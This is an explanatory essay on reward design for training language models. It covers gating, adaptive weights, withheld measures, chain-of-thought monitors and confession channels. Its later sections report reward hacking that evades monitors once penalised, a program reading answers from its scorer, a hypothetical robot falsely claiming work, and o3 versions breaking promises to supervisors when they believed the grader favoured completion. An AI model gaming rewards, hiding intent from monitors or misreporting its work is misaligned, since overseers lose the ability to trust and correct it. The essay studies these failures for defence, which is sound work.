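The condition let the model write longer solutions to hard problems, but it also led to more overlong answers. With GDPO, accuracy also rose on two of the four problem sets other than AIME, stayed the same on one and fell slightly on another. With GRPO, accuracy rose only on AIME and fell by about a percentage point on three other sets. Gating removed the reward for short wrong answers under both methods, so the difference must come from how they use the remaining rewards.

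Weights became more useful once the condition was in place. Reducing the weight on length from 1 to 0.25 then steadily increased the share of overlong answers, as a designer would expect. It therefore makes sense to set the condition before adjusting the weights.

The ungated reward did much less damage here than in the experiments of Li and colleagues. On most problem sets, accuracy after training was about the same as before or higher. The length limit was twenty times as long, and the starting model already solved many of the problems, so honest attempts could earn both rewards more easily. This fits the two-reward model, in which the shortcut loses its advantage if honest attempts often earn the auxiliary reward too. Setting a length limit that most correct solutions already meet, then tightening it later, may therefore be a simpler precaution than gating.

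### Letting the weights follow the scores

An easy reward can displace the main one even when its limit is generous. Yuan, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning*, trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct on mathematics with equal weights on accuracy, format and length. Answers of up to 2,800 tokens earned the full length reward. Between steps 35 and 40, the average total reward rose from 1.445 to 1.973, while accuracy fell from 0.258 to 0.090. Format and length together rose from 1.187 to 1.883, out of a possible 2. The model had learned to write short, correctly formatted answers that were wrong. These scored 2, which was also the most a correct answer could score without the required format.

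Their remedy, *adaptive multi-reward projection*, does not require the designer to name a main channel. It recalculates the weights during training and gives more weight to a channel in three circumstances:

- *Shortfall*: its average score is below the average of all the channels.
- *Volatility*: its scores vary widely relative to their average.
- *Lack of progress*: its average has stopped rising or has begun to fall.

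The method calculates one factor for each circumstance, multiplies the three factors and rescales the results so that the weights average 1. For channel i, with average score μᵢ, standard deviation σᵢ and recent change Δᵢ, the product is

softplus(k_s(μ̄ − μᵢ)) × (1 + cσᵢ/μᵢ) × softplus(−k_pΔᵢ).

Here μ̄ is the average over all channels, and softplus(z) = ln(1 + e^z), which is always positive and grows with z. The constants k_s, c and k_p set how strongly the weights respond. Yuan and colleagues used 5, 1 and 5 for mathematics.

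Suppose accuracy, format and length are all yes-or-no rewards. Accuracy averages 0.10, format and length both average 0.95, and none of these averages is changing. The weights become about 2.87 for accuracy and 0.07 for each of the others. A short, well-formatted but wrong answer now earns 0.13 instead of 2, and a correct answer earns at least 2.87.

These were the average scores on three sets of mathematics problems, out of 100:

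| Training | Accuracy | Format | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.9 | 25.6 | 56.4 |
| Equal fixed weights | 37.5 | 94.4 | 94.2 |
| Fixed weights with double weight on accuracy | 45.9 | 97.2 | 97.1 |
| Adaptive weights | 60.7 | 70.2 | 69.3 |

Compared with equal fixed weights, adaptive weights raised accuracy from 37.5 to 60.7, but the scores for format and length fell by about a quarter. The sum of the three scores also fell, so this is an improvement only for a designer who cares more about accuracy. Compared with the untrained model, adaptive weights improved all three scores, though accuracy rose by less than 5 points.

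That gain is uncertain because Yuan and colleagues report single runs, and the settings in the table gave the highest accuracy of those they tried. Other settings gave accuracies between 54.5 and 59.1, and the lowest of these are slightly below the untrained model's. They also did not train a model on accuracy alone or with gating, so their results do not show whether adjusting the weights is better than either.

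The collapse also depended on the training algorithm. With equal fixed weights, accuracy was 37.5 under GRPO, 52.5 under GDPO and 54.3 under PPO, an older method that trains a second network to predict rewards. Adaptive weights raised accuracy to 57.2 under GDPO and 57.8 under PPO. A designer who sees an easy reward take over under GRPO might therefore recover much of the lost accuracy by changing the algorithm.

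The benefit was clearer in a task where the model answered questions from retrieved passages and cited its sources. Under fixed weights, one answer cited the document that named the person the question asked about, but described a government department instead of giving the name. Adaptive weights raised correctness from 37.4 to 65.7 and citation quality from 81.0 to 85.4 for a Llama model with 8 billion parameters. Because both scores improved, the benefit does not depend on how much the designer values each one.

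### Choosing the channel to trust

Gating needs one of the rewards to serve as an anchor. To choose it, Li and colleagues propose training a separate copy of the model on each reward for 300 steps and measuring how far each copy has moved from the original. The reward that moves the model least becomes the anchor. They then discard the copies and start the main training from the original model.

The idea is that a shortcut often involves behaviour that the original model almost never showed, such as giving the same answer to every problem. The *reverse KL divergence* measures this change using text generated by the trained copy. It is the average, per token, of the logarithm of the text's probability under the copy divided by its probability under the original. On Qwen3-4B, it was 4.18 after training on brevity and 1.01 after training on correctness. Training on correctness changed the model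 least in every setting tested.

The measured divergence depends on whether the text comes from the copy or the original. Suppose a copy gives a strange answer 5% of the time that the original gave once in a million. The divergence is about 0.49 when measured on the copy's text but only 0.05 on the original's, because the strange answer almost never appears there. For Qwen3-4B, measuring on the original's text would have made brevity the anchor.

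However, as Li and colleagues acknowledge, a reward that changes the model little may still disagree with the true objective. A reward that every answer already earns gives GRPO nothing to learn from, so it would leave the model almost unchanged and become the anchor. A hack that the original model already uses often would also produce little change. When designers know which reward represents the main task, as they usually do for mathematics or programming, naming that reward as the anchor is simpler. The training test could still be a useful check, since a large change would be a reason to inspect what the model had learned.

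### When to use each remedy

Gating is the best-supported choice when there is one main task, its checker is reliable and the model succeeds at least some of the time. If the model almost never succeeds, gating removes the reward for shortcuts but leaves the model little to learn from. *What Broke & Why* recommends training on worked examples first, giving partial credit or starting with easier problems.

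The anchor also has to be harder to fool than the auxiliary channels, because gating protects the main reward from the others but doesn't correct errors in the main reward itself. If a program can pass by reading the expected answer from its scorer's memory, as o3's did, it satisfies the gate and receives every bonus as well.

Penalties for harm should usually stay outside a gate that depends on correctness. Otherwise, when an answer is wrong, the gate cancels any penalty for unsafe content along with the bonuses. The search agent's gate has a milder form of this weakness, since an agent that gives a completely wrong answer is not penalised for excessive searching.

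Adaptive weights suit a reward that has several important channels, such as correctness and citation quality, and no obvious anchor. But every channel has to be worth optimizing, because any of them may get a large weight. In the negative-answer experiment, fewer than 1% of the original model's answers were negative, so the shortfall rule would have given the worthless reward for negative answers more weight than correctness. GRPO's rescaling can also cancel the new weights when all the answers in a group are wrong.

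A small fixed weight is reasonable when the model already succeeds on most training problems and failure would be easy to correct. The designer should check the hardest problems separately and train for long enough to see a late collapse like the 30-billion-parameter model's. If two channels are essential, requiring both from the start can leave too little reward to learn from, as happened with the minimum. Li and colleagues leave several primary channels to future work. One untested approach is to train on the harder requirement first and add the other once the model can sometimes meet both.

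## Watching, withholding and changing channels

Gating, thresholds and adaptive weights change how strongly each reward channel influences a policy. A designer can also use channels to see why a system favours a plan, withdraw an incentive, or check what training has done, without adding any pressure on the policy.

### Predicting each reward separately

In 2021 Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, proposed splitting up an agent's predictions of reward while leaving the rest of its learning unchanged. The agent would have a learned *value function*, which predicts how much reward a thought or plan will bring, and a learned policy, which determines which thoughts and plans the agent considers. Byrnes expected the reward to be a sum of components that mean different things to the programmers, such as one for following yesterday's command and another for following last week's. Programmers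 normally add these up before the agent receives them, but in his design the agent receives them separately and learns to predict each one. It adds the predictions to compare plans and adds the prediction errors to update the policy.

Both sums are the same as before, so the behaviour is too. But the programmers can now look at the parts. Suppose a cleaning robot earns reward for tidy rooms and for praise from the household, and it is comparing two plans:

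| Plan | Tidiness | Praise | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean the kitchen | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| Claim to have cleaned the kitchen | 0 | 5 | 5 |

A single value function would contain only the totals. Byrnes's first reason for the change is that such totals explain almost nothing, because a high value looks the same whether an AI is planning to sabotage its programmers' controls or improving its reasoning in a way they would welcome. The separate predictions show that all of the false claim's value comes from praise.

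His second reason is speed. Storing values separately lets the robot respond as soon as the programmers stop counting praise. With a single value function, the simplest learning methods pass corrections back one step per episode, so a plan with 50 steps between the first decision and the reward would take about 50 episodes to correct. Byrnes compares this to a car whose wheels respond long after the driver turns the steering wheel. Retraining from scratch would be even slower, since he expected it to take a year or more for an advanced system.

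He thought this would add a few percent to the computation required. Learning a separate policy for each component would multiply it, so he left policy learning alone.

The drawback is that habits adapt slowly. The robot would still think of making the false claim, and might sometimes make it without consulting its values. Byrnes considered this acceptable because the dangerous plans are new and clever, and a system could hardly develop such plans without evaluating them along the way.

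That argument depends on the system's design. A language model trained with GRPO has no value function to edit, so removing a reward channel only stops further reinforcement. That is why a model could keep giving nine-token answers after the weight on brevity fell to zero.

Some readers of the proposal also objected that successor features already provide a value function with several dimensions. Another argued that slow adaptation is a problem only for agents without a model of their environment, since an agent with one can look ahead, see that praise no longer counts and change its plan at once. Psychologists use this difference to work out how a mouse has learned a maze. When they change the reward at the end, some mice need several visits before they choose differently, and others switch immediately. Byrnes did not fully agree with the objection, because designs vary widely both among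 agents with a model and among those without one. He has a point, since many planning systems look only a few steps ahead and use learned values for everything beyond, and those values would still include the old reward.

A third objection was that comparing plans requires only an ordering, not a single number for each plan. Byrnes agreed but could not think of a practical scheme that differed fundamentally from using a number.

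### Explaining a choice by its channels

Subtracting one plan's predicted rewards from another's explains the choice between them. The false claim is predicted to score 3 points lower than cleaning on tidiness but 4 points higher on praise, so the robot chooses it only because of praise.

With many channels, a full list of differences is hard to read. In 2019, Zoe Juozapaitis and colleagues proposed reporting the smallest set of advantages that outweighs all the disadvantages. Suppose the chosen plan is better than an alternative on three channels, by 6, 2 and 1 points, and worse on two, by 3 and 2. The disadvantages add up to 5, so the 6-point advantage is enough to explain the choice. Predictions can also be useful when they play no part in the decision. OpenAI Five, a system that played the video game Dota 2, had extra prediction outputs mostly to help its designers diagnose its behaviour.

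Such explanations are only as reliable as the channels. If the robot swept shards under the rug, the explanation would still be that it chose the careful plan. The split shows which channel a plan's score depends on, but the designer still has to ask whether the plan deserves that score. The split is most useful when it shows something surprising. For example, a designer who learned that nearly all the value of a coding plan came from the running-time channel would have good reason to read the code.

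### Reading the curves for each channel

Even without a value function, developers can record every channel's average score during training, along with figures such as the length of the answers. Some patterns suggest hacking, but each also has an innocent explanation:

| Pattern | Possible hack | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| The total rises while the main channel falls | An easy channel is displacing the main task | A brief dip while the policy learns a new skill |
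| A channel jumps almost to its maximum | The policy has found a template or keyword | The policy has fixed one simple, common mistake |
| Answers become much shorter | The policy is guessing | The policy has stopped wasting effort |
| Two channels that rose together move apart | The policy satisfies one check without the quality behind it | The policy has reached a real trade-off |

The first pattern is the strongest evidence, and it appeared in several of the 2026 experiments in which easy rewards came to dominate. The other patterns are reasons to read some of the model's answers.

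Shorter answers are an especially unreliable sign of reward hacking. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) compares three rewards for an agent that answers questions with a search tool: exact matches with the correct answer, partial credit for matching words (F1), and F1 with a format reward added. In the longest run, the two F1-based rewards rose while the agent made fewer tool calls and wrote less. With F1 alone, the agent had apparently become more efficient, since its share of exactly correct answers to held-out questions reached 35.2% at the end, the highest of the run, compared with 9.2% for the untrained model. Without that accuracy check, the same changes could easily have been an agent learning to skip the search. In a run with a different random seed, accuracy under the same reward collapsed between steps 130 and 190, so one good run does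 not show that a reward is safe.

The curves are least informative when a policy has learned to fool the main channel, because every score may then rise. Wang and colleagues observe that large models that hack their reward learn to look good under evaluation, and that this rarely looks like a total collapse.

### Keeping a measure out of training

To detect that kind of hacking, a designer needs a *withheld measure*, a score that never enters the reward. It does not have to be more accurate than the channels in the reward. Suppose a channel's score is an answer's true quality plus an error, each with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. If the designer generates 100 answers and keeps the one with the highest score, that score averages about 3.5. On average, half of it is quality and half is error, because picking the highest score also favours answers that the channel happens to overrate.

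A second measure that is equally noisy but makes unrelated errors would give the chosen answer a score of about 1.8 on average, which is the answer's true quality. The second measure is more trustworthy only because nobody used it to choose the answer. If the two measures shared half the variance of their errors, the second would give about 2.7 instead, so a withheld measure should use different evidence from the reward as far as possible.

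Testing a policy on new problems shows whether it has memorised its training problems. But a policy that has learned to fool a judge will fool the same judge on new problems too, so detecting this requires a new measure. For example, Mahmoud and colleagues' medical policies looked better to outside judges when the judges had the rubric and worse when they didn't.

A withheld measure also makes different reward designs comparable. In the search experiments, an average reward of 0.5 meant something different under F1 than under exact matching, so the reward curves could not show which of the three designs was best. The share of exactly correct answers to held-out questions could show this, although it was less independent of the design that rewarded exact matches than of the other two, which rewarded something closely related.

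A measure gradually loses its independence as people use it to make decisions. Suppose a developer saves 20 equally good versions of a model, and a test scores each with a random error that has a standard deviation of 1 point. The highest score will be about 1.9 points too high on average, so a developer who picks the final version this way needs another measure to estimate how good it is. The same is true of a developer who adjusts channel weights until the withheld score improves, although a few dozen such decisions put much less pressure on a measure than thousands of training updates do.

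### When a detector becomes a penalty

If a withheld measure detects hacking well, developers may want to add it to the reward. For reasoning models, the detector is often another language model that reads the *chain of thought*, the reasoning a model writes before its answer. OpenAI's *CoT Monitoring* (2025) used GPT-4o to check the reasoning of a stronger model, o3-mini, for reward hacking in programming tasks. Checking the reasoning could be far more effective than checking only the model's actions and outputs.

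Penalising whatever the detector flags can discourage hacking, or teach the model to hack without being flagged. Suppose honest attempts at a task earn 0.5 on average and hacks earn 1. The detector flags 90% of hacks that the model discusses openly in its reasoning, 10% of hacks that it does not mention and, by mistake, 5% of honest attempts. The average rewards are then:

| Penalty for each flag | Honest attempt | Open hack | Silent hack |
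|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.45 | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| 5 | 0.25 | −3.50 | 0.50 |
| 12 | −0.10 | −9.80 | −0.20 |

A penalty of 1 makes open hacks much worse than honest attempts, but leaves silent hacks better than either. In general, if the hack gains g over an honest attempt, and the detector flags silent hacks at rate q and honest attempts at rate f, a penalty of k deters silent hacking only if

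k(q − f) > g.

In this example, k has to be above 10. If the detector flags silent hacks no more often than honest attempts, no penalty is large enough.

The penalty may still help at first. If nearly all the hacks in the model's early answers are open ones, training moves it towards honest attempts until it discovers silent hacking. This fits OpenAI's finding that including the monitor in the reward produced more capable and better-aligned agents when optimisation was light, but that with more optimisation the agents learned to hide their intent while continuing to hack.

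Google ran into a similar problem by accident, when a penalty for hacking also applied to a model's written reasoning. The *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) analyses the effect in a small training run that was not part of any production model. Over the run, words associated with hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning. But features associated with hacking became 26% more common in its solutions, and the share of hacks it carried out without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

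As a rough estimate, if the number of hacks also rose by 26%, say from 100 to 126, silent hacks would have risen from 11 to 46, while openly discussed ones would have fallen only from 89 to 80. A developer who tracked only the suspicious words in the reasoning would have wrongly concluded that hacking had fallen by more than half.

In a comparable run where the grader could no longer see the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. That supports Google's view that the penalty caused the decline, though it is only one comparison. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) gives the incident as an example of why Google does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

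A model with more control over its reasoning can also hide its intentions better, and developers may not know how much control a model has. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, points out that Gemini 3.1 Pro, an earlier Google model, had more of this control than any current model, but nobody knew this when it was released because the test for it did not yet exist.

A safer response to an alarm is to stop the run, find the loophole and close it. This too favours hacks that the detector misses, because the developer fixes only the loopholes that the detector reveals. But the policy gets no reward for avoiding detection, so training does not teach it to do so.

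### Rewarding a separate report for honesty

OpenAI's 2025 work on "confessions" uses a separate channel to encourage a model to disclose its hacks. After its answer, the model writes a report on whether it followed its instructions. Training rewards the report only for honesty, and the report's contents do not affect the reward for the answer.

Suppose again that a hack earns 1 and an honest attempt 0.5, and that an honest report earns another 1. A model that hacks then receives 2 if it admits the hack, but only 1 if it denies it and the judge of the report recognises the lie. If training instead penalised detected hacks, admitting the hack would reduce the model's reward.

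This channel does not discourage hacking, because hacking and confessing earns 2, while an honest attempt with an honest report earns 1.5. Confessions therefore help developers find hacks, but developers still have to fix the reward or the environment. If they used the confessions to reduce the reward for the answers, the model would again have an incentive to conceal its hacks.

The two rewards also have to stay separate during training. If they were added together under ordinary GRPO, the reward for the report would also reinforce the answer. The policy could then learn to give answers that are easy to report on honestly, such as very short ones. To avoid this, the designer can apply the report's advantage only to the report's tokens.

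The method also depends on the judge. It works if telling the truth is the easiest way to get a high honesty score, which is most plausible for blatant hacks that leave evidence, such as a program that reads the answer from its scorer's memory. A confession cannot reveal an error that the model has not detected. The model could also learn to confess to faults it did not commit if the judge rarely checks such confessions.

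### Whether varied rewards teach a model to seek reward

A model trained on many different rewards might learn to work out what its grader will reward and do that, whatever its developers intended. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) call this *reward-seeking* in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. A shorter account of their work, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), distinguishes it from reward hacking with the example of a model that has learned to skip difficult tests in its code without ever thinking about the grader. That model is reward hacking but not reward-seeking. A reward-seeker may behave perfectly as long as it believes that the grader rewards good behaviour.

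Reward-seeking is hard to detect from behaviour alone, and a model's written reasoning does not always reveal it. Højmark and colleagues therefore changed what models believed about their graders. They trained one copy of a model on invented articles and reports in which the grader prefers a certain behaviour and the developers prefer the opposite. They trained a second copy on documents with the preferences reversed. The *grader gap* is the first copy's rate of that behaviour minus the second copy's. If the first copy does it 70% of the time and the second 40%, the gap is 30 percentage points in the grader's favour.

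They applied this to versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a training run aimed at capabilities, without safety training. In one test, the model had promised a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but could not complete its task without it. These are the rates at which it broke the promise:

| Stage of training | Believes the grader rewards completing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
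|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version already broke its promise about as often before reading any documents as after learning that the grader rewards completion, so the documents did not make it dishonest. They did show that it would keep its promises if it thought the grader wanted that. On 14 programming tests of harmless preferences, such as quotation mark style, the grader gap also tended to grow during training, while gaps between other authorities, such as users and developers, changed comparatively little.

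Training a model to hack also increased the gap. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b had an average gap of 33 points, compared with 86 for a version that other researchers had trained to hack.

These results show that reward-seeking can grow with training, but they don't show that variety is the cause, because the later versions of o3 had just had more training. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij and colleagues, presents a mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. It predicts that, with a fixed amount of computation, more varied training favours strategies that work across environments, such as seeking reward.

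Suppose training can reinforce 1,000 successful answers. In a single environment, a trick that works only there can be reinforced all 1,000 times. If the answers are spread evenly over 100 environments, each local trick can be reinforced only 10 times, while a habit of working out what the grader wants can still be reinforced 1,000 times. *Physics of RL* reaches a similar hypothesis with a toy model in which reward-seeking reasoning can be very rare before training and still dominate afterwards if the training is diverse enough.

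But doing what the developers intend is also a strategy that works across environments. Variety favours reward-seeking over honest work only where graders reward something other than what the developers intend, so the quality of the graders matters as much as their number. Reward-seeking does not inevitably grow, either. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to repeat the o3 result with Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. This was a course project on a different model with different training, so it limits how far the o3 result generalises but does not refute it.

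All this work concerns varied training, not reward channels specifically. A model that trains on one kind of problem with five fixed channels faces the same reward throughout, so it has no more need to work out what the grader rewards than a model with one channel. The concern is more plausible when the channels change from prompt to prompt, as with rubrics written for each question or weights that users can set. Researchers could test this by training copies of one model on the same problems with either a single reward, a fixed reward vector or a vector that changes between prompts, and then measuring the grader gap in each.
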